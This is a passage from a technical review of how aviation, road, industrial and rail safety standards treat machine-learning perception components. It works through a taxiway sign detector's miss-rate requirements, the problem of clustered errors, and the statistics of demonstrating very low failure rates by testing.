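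A model that makes errors can still count as correct if the requirement includes the acceptable detection rate. Suppose the component is required to detect 97% of aircraft within three kilometres. A model that detects 98% of them meets the requirement and so counts as correct, even though it misses one aircraft in fifty. The error rate is then part of the requirement instead of the fault tree, and the safety assessment has to justify the 97%.

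The danger is that a safety analyst later reads "correct" in the conventional sense and enters a failure probability of zero for the model in the fault tree. A developer can avoid this by stating, next to the threshold, how many missed aircraft the rest of the system must handle. A reviewer should look for that statement however the final standard treats failure rates.

### The FAA and the first applications

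The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It consists of principles and has no list of objectives like EASA's. One principle is to distinguish models that are fixed before they enter service from models that keep learning in use. American applicants currently agree on the details with the FAA for each project, much as applicants do with EASA.

The furthest along of these projects seems to be the Swiss company Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft and alert the pilot. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reports that the company was seeking level C certification for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. The FAA and EASA were working on them at the same time. In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet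 certified any safety-critical machine learning for civil aviation.

Predictions of the first approval have varied. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that warns of runway overruns to come first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists guidance, research and the rule proposal among the agency's recent work, but no approved product. This is only weak evidence that no product has been approved, because the list was not a register of approvals.

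These applications fit the level C limit well. They warn a pilot who can still look out of the window, and a missed warning leaves the aircraft roughly as safe as it was without the system. A false warning can make the aircraft less safe if it distracts the crew during a landing.

### Road vehicles

Road vehicle standards contain nothing like the level C limit, and cars on public roads already use learned perception. Developers have to combine several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian in glare.

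A developer using ISO 21448 first sets an acceptance criterion, which is the amount of remaining risk that is tolerable, often using accident statistics. The developer then derives a validation target from it, such as a distance the car must drive without braking hard for no reason. The standard prescribes neither value. Both normally describe how the car behaves, so they do not directly limit how often the model may be wrong.

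ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts these standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement to issue than a full ISO standard. The developer breaks the vehicle's safety requirements down into requirements on the AI system and its data, and supports them with an assurance argument. For a pedestrian detector, one requirement might limit the share of pedestrians missed within braking distance, with separate limits for daylight, night and people half hidden by parked cars. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify these limits, so the developer has to propose and defend them.

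UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, now in its third edition (2023). It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must cover, including gaps in training data. It sets no maximum error rate. A developer can conform by combining statistics and reasoning, as long as an independent assessor finds the argument coherent and the developer tracks measurable safety indicators once the vehicle is in use.

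A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would legally require manufacturers, in countries that apply it, to submit a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and report on the system's performance in service. A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft covers the driving system as a whole, so it addresses a perception model only through the manufacturer's safety argument.

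The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This covers every fatal accident for which the automated system is responsible, including those caused by bad predictions of what other drivers will do. Because the criterion counts deaths, a developer would have to estimate how often failing to detect a pedestrian leads to a collision, and how often such a collision is fatal, before using the criterion to set a limit on the model's errors.

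### Industrial systems and railways

IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning. One of its tables advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. The entry covers only a narrow fault-recovery technique, though people sometimes quote it as a ban on AI in safety functions. It gives little guidance on a trained model that detects people near a robot arm.

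ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, tries to fill the gap by sorting applications by how the AI is used and how well existing methods can deal with the technology. The uses range from making decisions within a safety function, through helping engineers develop one, to having no possible effect on safety. Class I technology can satisfy existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and find suitable methods to achieve them. For Class III, no such methods are known. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be Class I, while a deep network for camera images would at best be Class II.

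ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements and nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been preparing TS 22440 to follow it with requirements, guidance and examples. Meanwhile, developers can use the report's classification to explain to an assessor why existing methods are insufficient and what they will use instead, but they still have to meet the safety function's SIL target under IEC 61508.

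Railways have long required safety cases, but they have no established standard for learned components. The need for one arises mainly with obstacle detection for driverless trains. Most driverless metros avoid this need by keeping people off the track with fences, tunnels and platform doors. A driverless train on an open line would need another way to watch the track, and a camera with a trained model is an obvious candidate. The German research project safe.trAIn worked on how to argue the safety of such a detector for regional trains.

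It is hard to say how good the detector has to be. European rules on railway risk allow a developer to compare a new system with an accepted existing one or to estimate the risk explicitly. Trains often need more distance to stop than a driver can see, so there are many collisions that even an attentive driver cannot prevent. Comparison with human drivers is therefore attractive, because matching them would be a much less demanding target than SIL 4. But nobody has a complete record of how often drivers miss obstacles. If the developer estimates the risk explicitly instead, the function gets a tolerable hazard rate. That rate is usually checked against random hardware failures, and such a check would leave out the obstacles the detector misses.

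### Requirements by sector

| Sector | Document | Status | Limit on criticality | Is a quantitative claim required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, Europe | EASA Concept Paper | Issue 02 in use as guidance since March 2024; Issue 03 proposed June 2026 | Issue 02: level C for supervised learning, level D for unsupervised | Performance metrics always; failure probabilities if the system's safety assessment is quantitative |
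| Aviation, Europe | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | None in force yet | None in force yet |
| Aviation, international | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in October 2026, publication planned for 31 December | Level C; on the ground AL 3 and SWAL 2 (2025 draft) | A performance threshold; the model counts as software |
| Aviation, United States | FAA roadmap | Principles published in 2024 | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project |
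| Road | ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | None | Yes, but the developer sets the values, usually for the car's behaviour |
| Road | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | None | No set error rate; the developer proposes and defends one |
| Road | UL 4600 | Third edition 2023, voluntary | None | Measurable safety indicators, but no set error rate |
| Road | UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft agreed January 2026 and sent for a vote in June | None specific to learned components | A safety case for the whole driving system |
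| Industrial systems | ISO/IEC TR 5469, with TS 22440 to follow | Technical report, 2024, without requirements | None by SIL; sorts applications by technology and use | No, but the SIL target of the safety function still applies |
| Rail | General railway safety standards | In use; none specific to learned components | None specific to learned components | A hazard rate for the function; no settled method for the model's share |

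## Turning a system target into a requirement on the model

No regulator states how often a model may be wrong, so a developer has to derive that figure from the limit on the whole function. Pai does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. He starts with a limit of one failure in a thousand flight hours and concludes that the model can be allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten. Whether a model with that error rate meets the limit depends mostly on how its errors are spread over consecutive images.

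### The system and its target

A camera on the aircraft films the taxiway, and a neural network reports whether each image contains a No Entry sign. Conventional software then combines the results from twelve images to decide whether to confirm a sign. If it confirms one, a braking controller sends a warning to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of his analysis.

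The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs and stopping, and the system helps only if they are distracted. The system's safety assessment therefore rates a failed alert as minor, which means at worst a slight loss of safety margin or a little extra work for the crew. The limit for a minor failure condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Engineers can disagree about that rating. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) proposed assurance level D for a related detector if it only shows signs to the pilots, level C if it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis by itself. Pai's system triggers cockpit warnings, so a team following that scheme might start from the limit for major failures, which is a hundred times stricter than the limit Pai used.

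### From flight hours to signs

An aircraft in cruise passes no signs, so the team needs a limit per sign instead of per hour. It first has to decide how much of the hourly limit to allocate to the learned component.

Pai's fault tree starts from a malfunction of the alert, which can be a missing alert or a false one. The cockpit warning system, the braking controller, the learned component or other hardware can each cause the malfunction alone, so their probabilities add up and the learned component can have only part of the total. Pai keeps the budgets from an earlier assessment of the same system. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) allowed the component a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight of missing a sign. An average flight lasts four hours and involves two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the figure to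 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

The general conversion is

limit per sign = limit per hour × hours per flight ÷ signs per flight.

Pai does not state the hourly share, but 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the limit for the whole alert, reproduces his figure per flight: 10⁻⁴ × 4 ÷ 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Engineers must use judgement to decide how large each share should be, because the fault tree only lets them check that all the shares together stay within the limit.

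The limit per sign also depends on flight length and the number of signs passed per flight. If the same aircraft made one-hour flights and still passed two signs on each, the limit would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign. A safety case should therefore state the values it assumes for both, and someone should check them against each new operator's routes.

Units are easy to confuse at this step. Pai labels the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, but it is a per-sign limit, because it comes from dividing by the number of signs. The mislabelling is harmless here, because a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a whole flight with two signs is stricter than the same limit for each sign. But applying the whole-flight limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to each sign would double the permitted risk.

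### Voting over twelve images

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is about ten a second.

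The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It overlooks the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin:

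P(sign overlooked) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images contain the misses. For p = 0.1, the chance of exactly seven misses is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Eight or more misses add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the component overlooks about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. At p = 0.124 it overlooks 2 in 10,000, which is the limit. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests and at most 0.124 on new images in general. The gap allows for error in the test's estimate of the true rate and helps determine how many test images the team needs.

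The requirement on each image can be lenient even when the limit on each sign is strict, because the vote fails only if the network misses the sign in at least seven images. At a miss rate p of 0.1, it misses 1.2 images per sign on average. As long as p is small, the chance of overlooking a sign varies roughly as the seventh power of p. If the network missed one image in twenty instead of one in ten, the component would overlook about 5 signs in 10 million, a hundredth as many.

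The same effect makes the choice between minor and major seem almost unimportant. Rating the failed alert as major would tighten the limit a hundredfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign, but would lower the highest acceptable miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.06. A reviewer should be suspicious of a calculation in which halving the miss rate makes the system a hundred times safer.

The designers can also change the number of detections they require.

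| Detections required out of 12 | Misses that defeat the vote | Highest miss rate per image for 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |

These values come from the formula. Pai reads slightly higher values off a graph for the top and bottom rows, 0.177 and 0.087. The table leaves out false alarms, which is the only reason that requiring as few detections as possible looks best.

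### Dividing an hourly limit by the number of images

Someone who skips these steps might simply divide the hourly limit by the number of images in an hour. At ten images a second there are 36,000 of them, so a limit of one in a billion per hour becomes

10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image,

or about 3 errors in 100 trillion images. Even Pai's much looser limit of 10⁻³ per hour becomes 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than three million times stricter than 0.1. A team that trusted this calculation would probably conclude that no perception model could ever go into an aircraft.

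The division would be right if every image contained a sign and a single miss caused the failure. In this system, only about 24 images per flight count towards detecting a sign, twelve for each of two signs, and a failure requires seven misses among the twelve images of one sign. The division is more accurate for a system that reacts to single images. For example, if one false detection were enough to apply the brakes, nearly every image of an empty taxiway could cause a failure.

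### When the images fail together

The binomial formula treats the network's errors on the twelve images as independent, but the camera takes all twelve within 1.2 seconds. In that time the aircraft moves 19 metres, the sign grows in the picture by less than a third, and the light and the dirt on the lens hardly change. Dmitriev and colleagues required their training and test images to include rain, snow, fog, dawn and dusk, and any of these would affect all twelve images of one approach. If a parked truck hides the sign the whole time, or the network has never learned to recognise that kind of sign, the network will miss the sign in all twelve images and voting won't help.

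Scattered misses at a rate of 0.1 already use 0.5 in 10,000 of the budget of 2 in 10,000. All persistent causes, including snow on the sign, worn paint and low sun, must together stay within the remaining 1.5 in 10,000, or about one sign in 6,700.

Suppose the network misses one sign in a thousand in all twelve images. The component then overlooks more than one sign in a thousand, five times the limit. But the miss rate per image rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice in a test report.

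Less extreme conditions can raise the failure rate even more. Suppose 5% of approaches take place in fog, where the network misses 30% of images, and it misses just under 9% in clear air. Its average miss rate is still 0.1. Even if the images within each approach are independent, the vote fails for about 4% of the signs in fog. That is 2 signs in 1,000 over all approaches, ten times the limit.

The networks in the next table all miss one image in ten on average, and the component always requires six detections out of twelve.

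| How the misses are spread | Chance of overlooking a sign |
|---|---|
| Independently over all images | 0.00005 |
| One sign in 1,000 missed in every image, other misses independent | 0.001 |
| More misses in fog, as above | 0.002 |
| One sign in ten missed in every image, no other misses | 0.1 |
| Seven images missed at some signs, none at the others | 0.17 |

The last row shows the worst possible case. The network misses 1.2 images per sign on average, and a failure takes seven misses, so failures can occur at no more than 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17%, of the signs. A miss rate of 0.1 alone does not guarantee a lower failure rate. To be sure of meeting the limit however the misses are spread, a team would need a miss rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7 ÷ 12, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, which is more than 800 times stricter than Pai's requirement.

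A real network will fall somewhere between these extremes. Only recordings of whole approaches can show where it falls, and Pai presents no measurements of how strongly the misses depend on one another.

### Using independence only to set the requirement

Pai defends the independence assumption by saying he uses it only to set the requirements and leaves verification to real image sequences. He adds that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction". He also argues that a network that misses at random lies between one that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on random misses describe the worst performance the system can tolerate.

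The first part of the defence is sound, provided the team verifies the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. If the misses cluster, the component will overlook too many signs to meet that limit, whatever its miss rate per image. The safety argument then depends on the limit per sign, and the figure of 0.1 adds almost nothing to it. Testing the limit per sign is much harder than testing the rate per image, because a whole approach of twelve images counts as only one trial instead of twelve. A project short of time may be tempted to verify only the rate per image.

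The claim that the requirements meet the target "by construction" is weaker, because the construction assumes independence. Random misses lie between the two extremes, but clustered misses are worse than random ones. Every clustered pattern in the table above meets the per-image requirement but violates the per-sign limit.

The requirement per image can also reject a good component. A network might always miss a sign in the first five images, when the sign is farthest away, and always find it in the last seven. Its miss rate would be 5 in 12, or 0.42, yet the component would confirm every sign. Something like this is quite plausible, since distant signs are small. Pai's formula doesn't account for distance, because it gives every image the same chance of a miss.

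A developer can still use the 0.1 as a working target to compare candidate networks before there are enough recorded approaches to test them properly. It would be better to also divide the budget explicitly, with 0.5 in 10,000 for scattered misses and 1.5 in 10,000 for signs that the network misses persistently. The team would then have to list the likely causes of persistent misses and estimate how common each is. If fog alone used up the budget, the team could restrict the system to clear weather and tell the crew when it was unavailable.

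A team can detect clustered misses with far fewer recordings than it needs to test the limit itself. If misses were independent at a rate of 0.1, about 26 approaches in 1,000 would contain four or more. If the team finds 80, the formula is too optimistic for its network. A count near 26 is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a rare condition that hides the sign in every image of an approach.

Pai proposes a similar measure, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per set of twelve images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. That is about 2.2 misses, so three exceed the ratio. But a network with independent misses at a rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed it at 11% of signs, and the vote would still confirm nearly all of those signs. The ratio is therefore more useful for spotting a trend than as a pass mark for each approach.

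The recordings also have to come from the distances at which this system must detect the sign, between 85 and 66 metres. The 2023 sign classifier used images taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, but an aircraft at 30 knots needs 20 metres to stop even if the brakes come on at once. A miss rate measured on such images would be weak evidence of the miss rate at the longer distances.

### The earlier analysis

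In their 2024 assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues used the same speeds and the same twelve images but derived a looser requirement. According to Pai, the component needed only five detections, and the network could miss up to 19% of images. They used a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when there are many trials and each has a small chance of a miss. Neither condition holds well for twelve images and a 19% miss rate, and Pai notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial is more precise.

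With their values, the binomial formula gives a 4 in 10,000 chance of overlooking a sign, twice the limit. Lowering the permitted miss rate from 0.19 to 0.17 would bring the chance within the limit. The choice between the two distributions matters little compared with the effect of fog in the example above.

The two analyses also draw the boundary of the learned component differently. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the vote as part of the braking controller and call it tracking. Pai moves it into the learned component because he considers it too closely tied to sign detection to separate. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to the network and the vote together. A team that applied it to the network alone would require a miss rate 500 times lower than 0.1. The opposite mistake is to count the vote twice, which could happen if one group relaxed the requirement on the network because a vote follows,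 while another group counted the vote as a separate safeguard in the fault tree. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) from EASA and Daedalean, includes the integration of a network with filtering and tracking among its safety-assessment topics.

### What the method leaves out

The largest omission is false alarms. Pai considers only situations with a No Entry sign and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. He acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

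Requiring fewer detections to confirm a sign makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. If the network wrongly reports a sign in one image out of a hundred, independently each time, lowering the threshold from six detections to five makes a false confirmation about 85 times as likely. There are also far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses. Fifteen minutes of taxiing at ten images a second produces 9,000 images, and only 24 of them count towards detecting two signs. False detections also cluster, since a road sign beside a service road can appear in dozens of images in a row. Pai suggests that a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image, could cover false detections and confusion between signs as well as misses.

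He also leaves out robustness, meaning how well the network performs on disturbed or abnormal images, such as those from a vibrating camera or a wet lens. For later work, he proposes treating the 0.124 as a total and dividing it. A team might allow 0.1 for errors on ordinary images and 0.024 for failures caused by disturbances. To divide it this way, the team would have to know how often each disturbance occurs in service.

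Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) include robustness from the start in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They too use a fault tree to break a system target down into requirements on the learned component. They then estimate how often a trained classifier will be wrong on a random input, using the operational profile and evidence of how the classifier responds to small changes around known inputs. Pai points out that this estimate starts from a trained model and its data, whereas he starts from the safety target. A project could use his method to decide what miss rate it needs and theirs to estimate the rate its network achieves. Their measure applies to single inputs, so the team would still have to account for the dependence between images.

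The rest of the safety case has to cover several other assumptions. Pai assumes that the camera is working and calibrated, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that preprocessing introduces nothing harmful. He also treats the miss rate as constant, which holds only while the mix of airports, weather and signs stays the same.

The method is designed for yes-or-no answers, but many learned components output a quantity, such as the predicted change in an aircraft's path. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes an "exceedance rate" for such models, based on how often an output exceeds a set threshold. He leaves converting this rate into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work. Because a threshold turns each output into a pass or a fail, an engineer could apply the binomial formula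 to a vote over several outputs. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and errors in a predicted path probably persist from one moment to the next, as they do in images of the same sign.

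## Working out how much testing a target needs

Pai's limit for the sign detector is 2 overlooked signs in 10,000. A team could support the claim that the component meets this limit by recording about 15,000 separate approaches and finding that it confirmed the sign on every one. By the same reasoning, a limit of one failure in a billion hours would require about three billion hours without a failure.

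### Testing without a failure

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). A component that fails too often can still get through a test by luck, so the team has to make the test long enough for that to be unlikely. For a confidence level C, a component exactly at the limit should pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

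e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ.

At 95% confidence the logarithm comes to about 3.0, and at 99% to about 4.6.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% | Failure-free hours at 99% | Time for 1,000 units running 3,000 hours a year each (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 10 years |
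| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1,000 years |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% lengthens the test by about half, while making the limit ten times stricter lengthens it tenfold. The fleet column assumes that all units run the same version and that a unit's chance of failing doesn't depend on how long it has been switched on.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. To get a probability for the failure rate itself, an assessor also needs a prior belief about it.

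In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs nearly a hundred deaths. Driverless fleets have grown since then, so 275 million miles is less forbidding than it was, but 8.8 billion miles is still forbidding.

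### What a failure costs

One failure during the test doesn't defeat the claim, but it makes the test longer. The team now needs a test in which a component at the limit would fail no more than once with a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 4.7 ÷ λ.

| Failures observed | Hours needed at 95% | For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, with the fleet above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ λ | 12 months |
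| 1 | 4.7 ÷ λ | 19 months |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ λ | 25 months |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ λ | 31 months |

Before the test begins, the team should decide how many failures it will allow. If it plans for none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4.7 ÷ λ, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Developers will usually want to correct the fault instead, which changes the component. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad correction can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence in it. A retrained network deserves at least as much suspicion, since retraining can alter its output for any image. It is therefore right to restart the test after each correction, but a reviewer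 should ask how many restarts there were, because a component that stays at the limit through every retraining has a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen attempts.

A project that budgets only for the shortest test is quite likely to fail it even with an acceptable component. Suppose that Pai's detector overlooks 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted number. Over 15,000 approaches it would overlook 0.75 signs on average, so it would pass a test that allows no failures only 47% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, its miss rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. Allowing one failure lengthens the test to about 23,700 approaches and raises this detector's chance of passing to 67%.

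### The infeasibility results of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to the strictest targets. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. One unit would take more than a million years on average to fail. With ten thousand units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

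Correcting each fault that testing finds and extrapolating the improvement may still leave the testing impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers removed its first six bugs. They fitted a trend and extended it to the level the example requires, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second. On that trend, the program would reach the required level after testers removed 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

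Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while those that remain are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Testing faster than real time helps only if real inputs arrive slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers can't run it much faster than real time. The same is largely true of a camera system, and while replaying recorded images may be quick, recording new ones is slow.

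They also considered running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The team would find nothing wrong with its assumption of independence, and its estimate of the joint failure rate would be a thousand times too low.

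Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test. They start with an observer who knows almost nothing about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive a further t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand, and one chance in ten of another 9,000. To have an even chance of another billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but to conclude after a thousand hours that the program has an even chance of lasting a million, the observer must believe nearly that much at the start.

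They attribute the difficulty to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics can't fix. One remedy they discuss is to design the surrounding system to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Demonstrating that level with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, which is feasible for a well-funded test.

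### Replies to the infeasibility results

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that two opposed groups cite arguments like theirs or share their premise. Some practitioners conclude that asking for failure rates wastes money and tempts engineers to deceive themselves. Others say that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, aviation was right to certify software by its development process alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither conclusion. They think the calculation helps by showing when the evidence available before a system enters service gives limited grounds for confidence.

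They also deny having set a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though later writers often claim they did. How low a probability a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the team can pay for. Requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that of a proposed later reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

Standards also disagree about quantifying software reliability. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while stating that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods are not trustworthy. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful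 case, though probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

In *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, Bishop (2013) argues that a system can be safer than tests of its software can show. He summarises the conditions for this in a later mailing-list message, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (Bishop, 2016): something else in the system can usually prevent disaster, the software has few dangerous faults, and engineers are likely to fix a fault once it appears. Under these conditions, the software's initial failure rate makes little difference to long-term safety.

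Suppose a program has five dangerous faults, nine failures in ten lead to a successful correction, and a fallback prevents disaster in 99 failures out of 100. Each fault then causes an average of about 1.1 failures before it is corrected, and the expected number of disasters over the whole fleet's life is about 0.06, however quickly the faults show up. This argument works well for conventional software with a few faults. It is much less convincing for a perception model, which may fail under thousands of combinations of light, weather and background, and which nobody can correct one fault at a time.

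The targets in the 1993 results are also far stricter than those that now apply to learned components in aircraft. Butler and Finelli class rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate reliability, and EASA's level C limit normally corresponds to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence still takes 300,000 hours of testing. Ten test aircraft flying a thousand hours a year each would need thirty years, so even a moderate target is hard to demonstrate before a product has a fleet in service.

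### Counting labelled examples

For failures per demand, the calculation uses a number of trials instead of a number of hours. If a component fails on each trial with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team therefore needs

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ p.

Pai uses a different formula for his limit on missed images. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average. If η is the number of independent samples, ε the error the team will tolerate in the measured rate, and δ the chance of a larger error, then

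η ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²).

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between his limits of 0.1 in tests and 0.124 on new images, and δ to 0.001. The test then needs 7.60 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 images. He chooses δ to be of the same order as the safety limit, but the two don't need to match, because δ is the chance that the test result is misleading and the safety limit is how often the component may fail.

Pai calls the number pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative, without working it out. It uses the fact that a measured rate varies less from sample to sample when the true rate is far from one half:

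n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ ε².

For the same δ, z is 3.29, which gives about 6,800 images with p = 0.1 and about 8,200 with p = 0.124. Hoeffding's inequality requires three to four times as many because it doesn't use p and must cover the worst case.

The difference becomes very large for strict limits. The next table shows how many samples each method needs to support the limit with 95% confidence, assuming no errors occur. The 2 in Pai's logarithm becomes a 1 because only a rate that is too high matters here.

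| Limit per input | Hoeffding | Zero-failure binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 150 million | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 billion |

Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of 1 ÷ p, so at one in a million it is half a million times larger than the binomial one. At ten cents a label, the binomial method's three million labels would cost $300,000, and Hoeffding's 1.5 trillion would cost $150 billion. The normal approximation doesn't help with error probabilities this small. When a test finds no errors, the approximation estimates both the error rate and its uncertainty as zero, so a single correctly handled image would appear to prove any limit.

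These formulas apply to a model that the team fixed before looking at the test data. If the team tries a thousand candidate networks on the same test set and keeps the best, some of that network's measured performance is luck. Replacing 2 with 2,000 in the logarithm of Pai's bound can allow for this, and it roughly doubles the required sample to 50,400.

Using training data causes a far bigger problem, because training in effect picks one network from all those it could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions, so the same correction would require about 77 billion training images. Researchers have found tighter bounds than this crude count, but the example shows why it is hard to get a useful bound on EASA's generalisation gap from training data alone. A separate test set avoids the problem if nobody has used it to choose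 the model.

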